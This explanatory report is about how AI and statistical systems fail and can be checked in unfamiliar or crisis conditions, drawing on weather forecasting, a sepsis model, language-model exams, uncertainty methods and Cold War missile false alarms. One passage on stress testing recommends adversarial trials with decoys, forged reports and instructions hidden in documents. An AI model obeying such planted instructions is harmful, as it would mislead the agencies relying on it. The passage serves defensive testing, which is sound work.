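Weather provides the best evidence on unfamiliar conditions, because records are broken somewhere every year and instruments measure the result. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the weather broke the record for that place and calendar month. They took the records from 1979–2017, the years on which the AI models they tested had trained. For 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

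Across all days, three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) were mostly more accurate than HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate, almost regardless of how far ahead the forecast was made. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement among them was weak evidence that they were right.

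Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models it tested forecast a single value and were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the evidence makes highs of 34°C and 40°C equally likely tomorrow. Training favours a forecast of 37°C, which has the smallest expected squared error. If the high then reaches a record 40°C, the model appears to have missed it, even though it accounted for that risk. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast either 40°C or 34°C.

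Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of model runs that give a range of outcomes. They tested two newer AI models against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat forecasts for 2022. They also included that ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since forecasters rarely use raw output. In the table, the Brier score is for forecasts three days ahead, and a ratio above 1 in the last column means records happened more often than forecast.

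| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on heat records | Records hotter than every run | Records observed ÷ records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

On this evidence, the physics-based ensemble was the overconfident one, because its range was too narrow. About four in ten records were hotter than its hottest run. When London broke its heat record in July 2022, the temperature was higher than in every physics-based run, even those made 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen's, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

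*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports part of this argument using the same three AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested. With the same statistical correction applied to every model's output, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. Their poor results on records therefore seem to come more from how users read the output than from missing information. But Wessel and colleagues describe such corrections as in-sample, because researchers fit them to the same cases they score, which nobody has before the event.

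The ranking of AI and physics-based forecasts also depends on which weather data they are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, one with 795,818 heat records and the other with 622,799. Only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble on the first reconstruction. Results on the second were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours. The AI models again did better, by 7% to 19%, when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations. However, about half the station records were hotter than every AI run, and 62–63% were hotter than every physics-based run.

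Both studies can be right. Anyone who relied on a single temperature forecast from one of the older AI models would have underestimated record heat, with the largest errors when they were most dangerous. Not all AI forecasts have this weakness, and the best ensembles now predict record heat better than the physics-based system they were tested against. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable. They do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly, and they leave open whether their results hold for rarer hazards such as extreme rain. Messori and colleagues found that almost all published tests on record-breaking events used older, single-value models, so there is little evidence on newer ones.

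Hurricanes also show that a physics-based model is not automatically the safe choice in unusual conditions. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a preliminary analysis of Hurricane Isaias by the weather company HurriLab. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles were at least 24 hours late and too far west, with track errors more than double the five-year average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that, across 178 tropical cyclones, two operational AI models had a larger relative advantage over the European ensemble near cyclones than worldwide.

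A model can forecast one aspect of a storm very well and another badly enough to be dangerous. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the European Centre's AI model forecast storm tracks very well in 2025 but predicted storm strength less accurately than a forecast based on past averages. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third when applied to the 2025 storms, but it does not yet cover the ensemble that forecasters prefer. People have also outperformed models in some of the hardest cases. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that between 2023 and 2025 the National Hurricane Center's forecasters detected more cases of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, than the models available to them. Most of that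 period predates the Center's use of AI models, so the advantage may not last.

*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's newer model predicted cyclone tracks and strength slightly but consistently better than WeatherNext 2. But its predicted ranges for strength and size were generally too narrow more often than the older model's, perhaps because the larger model had fitted its training storms too closely. An agency that upgraded after checking only average error would not know to trust these ranges less.

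### Hospitals, missing information and small changes

A well-known hospital failure involved the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on data from three health systems and reported discrimination (the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) of 76% to 83%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found discrimination of 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the score flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Different patients may not explain the whole gap, because Epic had also defined sepsis differently.

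The pandemic then changed the hospital's mix of patients, and in April 2020 Michigan switched the alerts off because so many were false alarms. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe the old version, but they are still a good reason to ask where a vendor's test cases came from and to repeat the test locally.

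Language models can fail in a similar way when information is missing. One test removes the right option from multiple-choice medical questions, so that the only good response is to say that none of the others fits. Confidence in every remaining option should then drop sharply. Some models abstain, but others still choose a wrong option with high confidence. Vague or ambiguous wording in a case description can also reduce a model's accuracy more than its confidence. A medic who asks for advice based on an incomplete casualty report therefore risks getting a confident wrong answer.

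Sometimes a very small change to a question is enough to make a model fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 current models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a set correctly, four times each, averaged 86%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91% and 63%.

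Success on three questions in a set was often a poor guide to success on the fourth. When one of the 12 best models made errors over repeated attempts at a set, they were usually all on one question. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 errors on the other three questions combined. A tester who had chosen only those three would have concluded that current models could do the task.

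In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition Kelly and colleagues had changed. A crisis often differs from its best-known precedent in one important detail, so this kind of error matters more than its share suggests. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55% to 98% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on images. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to fix such errors when teams use language models to assess damage from photographs.

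When the models failed a question, they usually gave no warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures do not show which company's models give the most informative warnings. The exam overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because its writers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

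### Designing a stress test

A stress test measures accuracy and confidence separately under each kind of change that might occur. Picking test cases at random, the usual method, makes the test too easy. If 500 photographs of one earthquake are split at random, the model trains on streets next to the ones in the test. Testers should instead hold out all the photographs of one earthquake, train the model on the other earthquakes, and repeat this for each earthquake in turn. They can hold out whole regions in the same way, or train on data up to a certain year and test on later data.

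A buyer usually cannot retrain a commercial system, so the next best option is to ask the vendor which places and years the training data cover, then collect test cases from outside them. With language models, testers can use events that happened after the training data end. They can also change one decisive fact in the description of an old crisis, much as Kelly and colleagues altered riddles, and check whether the advice changes accordingly.

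Next, testers degrade the inputs in steps from mild to severe, for example by blurring images, delaying reports, switching off a sensor or deleting the most important paragraph of a briefing. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) tested a weather model this way by adding random errors to the starting conditions for its hurricane forecasts. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, so testers mainly need to check whether the model's confidence falls with it. If they delete all the useful evidence, confidence should return to roughly the base rate.

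To test how the system handles deception, a separate team should try to fool it with decoys, forged reports and instructions hidden in documents. The team should have time to learn from its failures, as a real enemy would. The results should include the most damaging trick the team found and how long it took to find, because an average over all the attempts would mostly reflect the weak ones.

The test must also include cases in which nothing happened. If testers score a conflict-warning system only on crises that ended in war, a system that always predicts war will get every case right. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, and it also affects tests on record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues checked for it by also scoring the cases in which a model had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and their conclusion held. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting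 results for record-breaking events separately from those for ordinary extremes. They also recommend giving every model the same starting data and judging the forecasts against measurements that did not come from any of the models.

The table gives results for an imaginary system, G, that labels buildings as collapsed or standing. Testers used 400 images in each condition.

| Condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
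|---|---|---|---|
| Random test images | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| Country absent from training | 89% | 78% | 11 points |
| Earthquakes after training | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| Added smoke and blur | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Planted decoys | 93% | 41% | 52 points |

Smoke lowers accuracy a lot, but this is fairly harmless because confidence falls too, so users can see that they need to check. The unfamiliar country is more dangerous, even though accuracy is higher there than in smoke, because confidence hardly changes. Decoys raise confidence while most answers are wrong. Pooling the five rows would give an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 73%, which describes none of these conditions well. An emergency agency could accept G's stated confidence nearly unchanged in smoke, subtract about 11 points from it in the new country, and refuse to use G alone where an enemy has reason to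 build decoys.

The people who will rely on a system should see these results before a crisis, and ideally help run the tests. CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing so that they can recognise failures later. The US National Weather Service says the National Hurricane Center tested AI models thoroughly with its partners before using any for operational decisions in 2025, and that forecasters then adopted them gradually as they gained experience.

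### What a stress test cannot show about an unprecedented event

A stress test covers only changes that the testers have seen before or can imagine. If nobody had imagined the phone network failing, no tester would have removed the calls from the worst-hit districts, and the damage model would have passed. Testing more conditions helps but does not remove this limit.

A model can also succeed on a held-out case because its training data included similar cases from elsewhere, which may not be true of the next event. In 2024 Dubai had rainfall roughly twice the highest value for that region in the training data, and two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues cite research that attributes this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. Holding out a region therefore tests whether a model can apply what it learned from other regions, and provides little evidence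 of how it would handle an event that has no counterpart anywhere.

A system may be right because it predicts the usual pattern and events happen to follow it. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. AI models forecast the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which underestimated its speed, but the AI models did not reproduce the extreme drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had simply learned how fast fronts typically move. If so, they would have forecast an unusually slow front badly.

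Testers also usually have very few independent cases. A tester who holds out 12 past crises and finds no serious failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22% (0.78^12 is about 5%). Even that limit assumes that the next crisis will resemble the 12 about as closely as they resemble each other, so it doesn't apply to a crisis that is less similar.

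## Recognising during a crisis that a case is unfamiliar to the system

Stress tests can't cover an event that nobody imagined, so staff also need a way to notice during the crisis that a case is unlike anything in the system's training data. Because nobody knows the right answer at that point, a warning has to come from the input, the system's output, or its record on earlier cases. The main methods are detectors of unfamiliar inputs, ensembles, and conformal prediction. Each gives useful warnings in some conditions, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 each failed in others, often with no visible sign.

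### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector gives each input a score and raises a warning if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the highest probability the model gives to any answer. If a ship-recognition model gives 55% to "tanker", 40% to "cargo ship" and 5% to "ferry", the score is 55%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector would raise a warning because the score is too low.

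A classifier's confidence score measures doubt about which of its labels fits an image, not whether any of them fits. A photograph of a tanker beside a cargo ship gets a low score even if the training data contained hundreds like it. A warship gets a high score if its hull resembles a tanker's, although the system never saw one in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence-based scores on 14 image classifiers. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

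A distance-based score ignores the probabilities and measures how far the input is from the training data. It uses the network's features, the list of numbers to which the network reduces an input just before choosing a label. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new input's features, μ is the average features of a class, and Σ is a measure of how much the features vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the class that gives the smallest D². If the features vary independently, D² is the sum of their squared distances from the average, with each distance measured in standard deviations. With two features, an input that is one standard deviation from the average on one and six on the other scores 1 + 36 = 37, while a typical training case scores about 2. A distance-based score would probably catch a faulty sensor that triples a reading,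 which a confidence-based score can miss.

But distance reflects only the differences the network learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with a discrimination of 54%, barely better than chance. Irrelevant features also add noise. Keeping only the most relevant features raised discrimination by more than ten points, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. *CORE* (2026) describes another problem, which affects scores that use the nearest training cases. With many features, a few training cases become the nearest neighbours of a huge number of inputs, which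 makes unfamiliar inputs look deceptively close.

A detector's published record is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that rankings of detection scores change with the dataset, the type of network and the training method. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) compared eight scores, five of them distance-based, on images of skin lesions, and all had a discrimination of 39% to 45%, which is worse than chance. Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a confidence score to a distance score. An agency that wants a detector should therefore include it in its own stress tests.

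### Ensembles

An ensemble here is several models trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Its forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, and the amount they disagree is a rough measure of model uncertainty.

The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no forecast is entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The entropy of the average forecast splits exactly into two parts:

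total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

Suppose five models forecast whether each of two levees will fail tonight.

| | North levee | South levee |
|---|---|---|
| Members' forecasts | 66%, 68%, 70%, 72%, 74% | 95%, 95%, 95%, 60%, 5% |
| Average forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Average uncertainty | 0.88 bits | 0.42 bits |
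| Disagreement | under 0.01 bits | 0.46 bits |

An emergency manager who saw only the models' average predictions would treat the two levees alike. At the north levee, every model's prediction is uncertain. At the south levee, most of the models predict one outcome with near certainty and one predicts the opposite just as confidently, so at least one of them is probably badly wrong about this case, though the disagreement does not show which.

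Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who could check only 10% of an ensemble's answers. The share of errors they found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when they picked cases by disagreement alone than when they picked by total uncertainty. Reviewers who go by disagreement alone miss cases like the north levee, where a forecast of "failure" will be wrong three times in ten even if all the models are perfect. The simulation was simple, and the models in real ensembles share more of their mistakes. Still, the result suggests using total uncertainty to decide which answers to check, and disagreement to decide what kind of help to look for.

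Disagreement among ensemble members is also an indirect signal of unfamiliarity. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that the calculation does not compare the input with the training data. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently, and members that have learned nearly the same thing will agree on a wrong answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, further training drives disagreement to zero while the real model uncertainty stays the same.

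When conditions differ from the training data, disagreement among the models in an ensemble does not always rise with their errors. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used ensembles to forecast El Niño in simulations of a warming climate. Disagreement reliably rose as the forecasts got worse, while the members' average uncertainty became a less reliable guide to error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), five models predicted the results of an agent's actions. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those the agent normally took, and 0.03 when they were random. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members of another kind of ensemble, used on data such as road traffic, kept agreeing as their errors grew.

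Disagreement among an ensemble's models can rank cases well and still understate how large the errors are. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. In the most unfamiliar conditions, the ensemble's ranges were usually wider where its errors were larger (a median correlation of 0.65). But the ranges contained the true value 60% of the time, when they should have contained it 95% of the time. Staff could have used them to choose which forecasts to check first, but not to judge how wrong a forecast might be.

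### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate. It needs only the model's outputs and a record of past outcomes, so a buyer can add it to a commercial system without the vendor's help.

Suppose a flood agency wants a range that contains a river's peak height 90% of the time, and has 99 past floods that the developers did not use for training. The agency would:

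1. Run the model on all 99 floods and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Say it is 0.8 metres.
4. Report each new forecast as a range of 0.8 metres either way. A forecast of 5.0 metres becomes 4.2 to 5.8 metres.

If the new flood is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest and falling within the range. This holds even for a poor model, which gets a wide range. The method also works for labels. The agency can score each past case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. If the 90th-smallest score is 0.85, each new set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. A set of five diagnoses is a warning that the model can't tell them apart.

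The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. Even then, it covers only an average over cases. Suppose that 900 of the next 1,000 floods are slow lowland floods, whose ranges are right 95% of the time, and 100 are flash floods, whose ranges are right 45% of the time. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 correct ranges, which meets the promised 90%, but the range given to a manager facing a flash flood is more likely to be wrong than right.

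Scarce records limit the method further. With 99 past cases, the highest target that gives a finite range is 99%, and with nine it is 90%. As in a calibration test, the past cases must also be separate events. Lawal and colleagues compared taking calibration readings from engines already used in training with setting whole engines aside. Reusing the training engines lowered coverage (the share of ranges that contain the truth) by 2 to 6 percentage points on new engines, and by up to 12 points in the worst group.

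### How coverage holds up under shift

Machine-learning models rely on new cases resembling those in their training data. A crisis breaks that assumption, and the measured losses in performance are large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) took five kidney-disease models developed on one group of patients and tested them on another. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicted the strength of steel that came from a source missing from the training data. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight supply-chain models through the COVID-19 pandemic. The hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues included a power plant on days hotter than any in the training data and jet engines with a new kind of fault.

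| Cases | Target | Coverage in familiar conditions | Coverage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, five models | 90% | 80–98% | 21–25% |
| Strength of steel | 90% | 91% | as low as 38% |
| Supply chains, eight tasks | 90% | 84–99.9% | 12–99.9% |
| Engineering, three conformal methods, average of seven datasets | 95% | 96% | 48–75% |

The size of the sets often did not reveal the problem. In the steel tests, the average width of the range stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals while coverage fell by more than half. In Lee's worst cases, the sets got smaller as coverage collapsed, so the system would have looked more certain to a user. One of those models predicted shipping conditions and relied heavily on the sales document number. Almost all the later numbers were new, and the model's coverage fell from 94% to 22%. Coverage for a model that predicted the sales office stayed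 at 99.9% through the same months.

One version of the method, weighted conformal prediction, does warn that cases are unfamiliar. It gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and if too few do, it returns an infinite range, which amounts to abstaining. It needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions but no outcomes, which makes it more practical in a crisis than most corrections. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, it abstained on 85% of cases. For the rest, the share of ranges that were right was mostly close to the 95% target, but on one dataset, about the strength of old concrete, it answered 3% of cases and only 67% of those ranges were right. The method uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change in what they mean, such as when districts are silent because they have lost their phones.

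### Adapting as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. It widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success:

next miss rate = current miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − outcome)

The outcome is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the setting from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range slightly, while a success raises it from 10% to 10.05%. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the setting stays level only when the ranges are right 90% of the time.

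This works however the conditions change, but the guarantee is weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. With the settings above, the actual miss rate after T outcomes is certain to be within 181/T of the target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target therefore takes 3,620 outcomes, which is about five months of hourly readings or ten years of daily ones. The method usually adapts faster than this worst case. A larger step speeds it up but makes the ranges erratic. With a step of 0.05, three misses in a row push the setting below zero, and the next range includes every possible value.

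The adaptive method has worked in a financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily swings in share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. The ordinary method's ranges failed during the crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90% coverage. But with share prices, the outcome is known every trading day, and Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over two-year windows, which could hide a month of poor coverage.

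In most other crises, outcomes arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each outcome arrives ten steps after its forecast, the method splits into ten separate sequences, each learning from one outcome in ten. The bound becomes ten times looser, so the 3,620 outcomes become 36,200. Late outcomes may also be out of date. In the simplest process El Halabi and Brandt studied, the correlation between the latest known error and the next error to be predicted is e^(−r), where r is the delay divided by the time over which errors stay related. If an intelligence team learns after ten days whether an assessment was right, and the situation changes every two days or so, r is 5 and less than 1% of the correlation is left.

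Quick feedback does not guarantee useful answers either. In Lee's three worst tasks, the adaptive method recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage, but mostly by listing nearly every possible answer. For one task with 459 possible answers, its sets contained roughly 340 to 410 of them. Hourly river gauge readings or a hospital's vital signs could probably support the adaptive method, but an assessment of an adversary's intentions almost certainly could not.

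### What to do when a warning appears

The easiest response to a warning is to compare the inputs with a second source to find any that are broken, such as a stuck sensor or an empty field. If the inputs are sound, the user has to choose between getting more data, switching to a simpler model and using a manual procedure.

Gathering more data is the best choice if the data can arrive before the decision is due and could settle the doubt. At the south levee, an engineer's inspection might quickly show which models are wrong. At the north levee, where the models' predictions are all similarly uncertain, an inspection would help only if it provided information the models don't already use.

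A simpler model helps if it does not depend on whatever has changed. A shipping model without the document number, for instance, might have done better in the pandemic. But no type of model was reliable in every test by Lawal and colleagues. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, models built from decision trees predicted the same heating needs as for the glassiest buildings in that data (22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, when the true figure was 25.4). An ensemble of neural networks followed the trend and came closer, at 24.5, but its average error across all seven datasets was about twice that of the tree-based models. How well a model did after tuning on familiar data also did not predict how it would do in the hardest conditions, so an agency should use stress tests to choose its fallback and have it ready before a crisis. Retraining is too slow for most emergencies,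 and its benefit is uncertain. In Lee's tests, quarterly retraining raised coverage by 19 percentage points on one task but left it at 2% on another.

If there is no time to gather more data and no tested substitute for the system, staff can only fall back on a human procedure. The University of Michigan did something like this when it switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. This works only if enough staff still know the procedure, and false warnings use up their time.

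Suppose an agency's system sorts 1,000 damage reports a day. A detector flags 5% of familiar reports and 40% of unfamiliar ones, which is slightly better than the average Li and colleagues found. Staff spend 20 minutes on each flagged report.

| | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar reports | 20 | 500 |
| False warnings | 49 | 25 |
| Correct warnings | 8 | 200 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 14% | 89% |
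| Unfamiliar reports with no warning | 12 | 300 |
| Staff time | 19 hours | 75 hours |

Suppose the system is right on 90% of familiar reports and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and staff working by hand are right on 80% of both. On an ordinary day, sending every flagged report to staff adds about five errors on familiar reports and prevents about three on unfamiliar ones, so the agency spends 19 hours of work to get slightly worse results. In the crisis, the same rule prevents about 78 more errors than it adds. The ordinary-day loss would be smaller if the familiar reports flagged were mostly ones the system often gets wrong, as they tend to be with confidence-based scores. The detector may therefore be worth having for a crisis even if it seems a nuisance for months beforehand, as long as it is still switched on when the crisis comes.

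The number of warnings is also more informative than any single warning. A jump from 57 a day to 225 is too large to be chance, even though each warning is weak evidence. It shows that conditions have changed, but not that the advice has become worse. Standard tests for distribution shift raised the alarm on all eight of Lee's tasks, including the one that lost no coverage, and the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the damage. When warnings surge, staff should therefore check a random sample of all reports by hand, including those with no warning. If the system does badly on the sample, the agency should stop using it for the whole category of reports, because removing only the flagged ones would leave the system handling 300 unfamiliar reports a day.

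## Adjusting the stated probability for base rates and for errors in the model

Even when a system has tested well and nothing suggests the present case is unfamiliar, someone still has to work out what its answer means. Two corrections can be done by hand. One combines the system's output with the base rate, and the other allows for the chance that the model is wrong altogether.

### Combining an alarm with the base rate

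Suppose a warning system detects 99% of missile attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of cases with no attack. Before the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is 1%. In 100,000 such cases there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. The other 99,000 cases would produce 99 false alarms. So 990 of the 1,089 alarms, or 91%, would be real.

Now suppose that a crisis raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, perhaps because of jamming or unusual military exercises. There would be 4,950 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is real would drop to 17%, although the operator would see exactly the same thing on the screen. Bayes' rule gives the same results in one line:

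odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

In calm conditions, the ratio in brackets is 990, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 1. In the crisis, the ratio is 19.8, which turns the same starting odds into 1 to 5. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points (priors).

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after it, with 0.1% false alarms | Chance after it, with 5% false alarms |
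|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 91% | 17% |
| 10% | 99% | 69% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

The same alarm from the same equipment can imply almost any probability of attack, depending on the prior, which is how likely an attack was judged to be before the alarm. A vendor can supply the detection and false-alarm rates, but the prior has to come from the people using the system, and they may never state it. A crisis makes an attack more likely, but the prior would have to rise from 1% to about 34% to offset a 50-fold increase in the false-alarm rate.

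The prior must also cover the same period as the false-alarm rate. If 1% is the chance of an attack this year, the chance for tonight is about 1 in 36,500. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a night, an alarm tonight would then have a 2.6% chance of being real, rather than the 91% obtained by using the yearly figure.

Many systems give a probability instead of an alarm, and that probability already contains a base rate, the one in the training data. To replace it with the current one:

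corrected odds = stated odds × (current base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

Developers often train models of rare events on equal numbers of cases with and without the event. If a conflict-warning model trained that way outputs a 90% chance of war, and war actually follows 2% of such crises, the corrected figure is 16%. The correction can also raise the probability. The triage model that learned from winters in which 2% of feverish patients had a dangerous infection might output a 10% chance of infection for a patient. If an epidemic raises that share to 30%, the corrected figure is 70%.

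This adjustment works only if the signs still mean what they did in training and nobody has already made it. With a language model, users usually can't tell what base rate its answer reflects, so it is safer to treat the answer as an alarm and use the detection and false-alarm rates from tests.

### What the officers reasoned in 1979, 1980 and 1983

American and Soviet officers judged missile warnings like these several times during the Cold War. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards waters off Oregon. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, kept repeating that it had high confidence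 in the system. The duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) confirms that it was a false alarm.

A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was falling out of orbit. High confidence that a radar has detected something therefore does not imply high confidence that a missile is coming.

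Odom added that calls at this lowest warning level came two or three times a year, which is enough to estimate a rough base rate. If the chance of an attack was 1% a year and an actual attack would always have triggered a call, about one call in 250 would have signaled an actual attack.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered NORAD's live display and showed a mass attack. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for the President, which Odom passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officials noticed within a minute that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars showed nothing either, although the display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officials judged the warning false in under six minutes.

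In a better-known version, Brzezinski was told at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) takes this story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, who said Brzezinski told him. Brown did not mention the story, and wrote that the anomalies had made a conference with the President unnecessary.

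On 3 June 1980, displays at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and then a large number. Bomber crews started their engines. The suspected cause was a 46-cent chip that replaced some of the zeros with 2s in routine messages reporting "000" launches. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the sensors had detected no launches. The command centres then kept a telephone line open between them so that people could overrule a false display.

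In the most famous case, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He decided that the reports were false, and in later interviews he gave several reasons, some better than others.

His best-known reason, reported in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), was that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He had often heard that a real attack would be massive. That was sensible evidence, but the false attack shown on American displays in November 1979 was massive and would have passed the same test. A small first salvo was also conceivable. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a single Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995 because it looked on radar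 like a US missile on a path that could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

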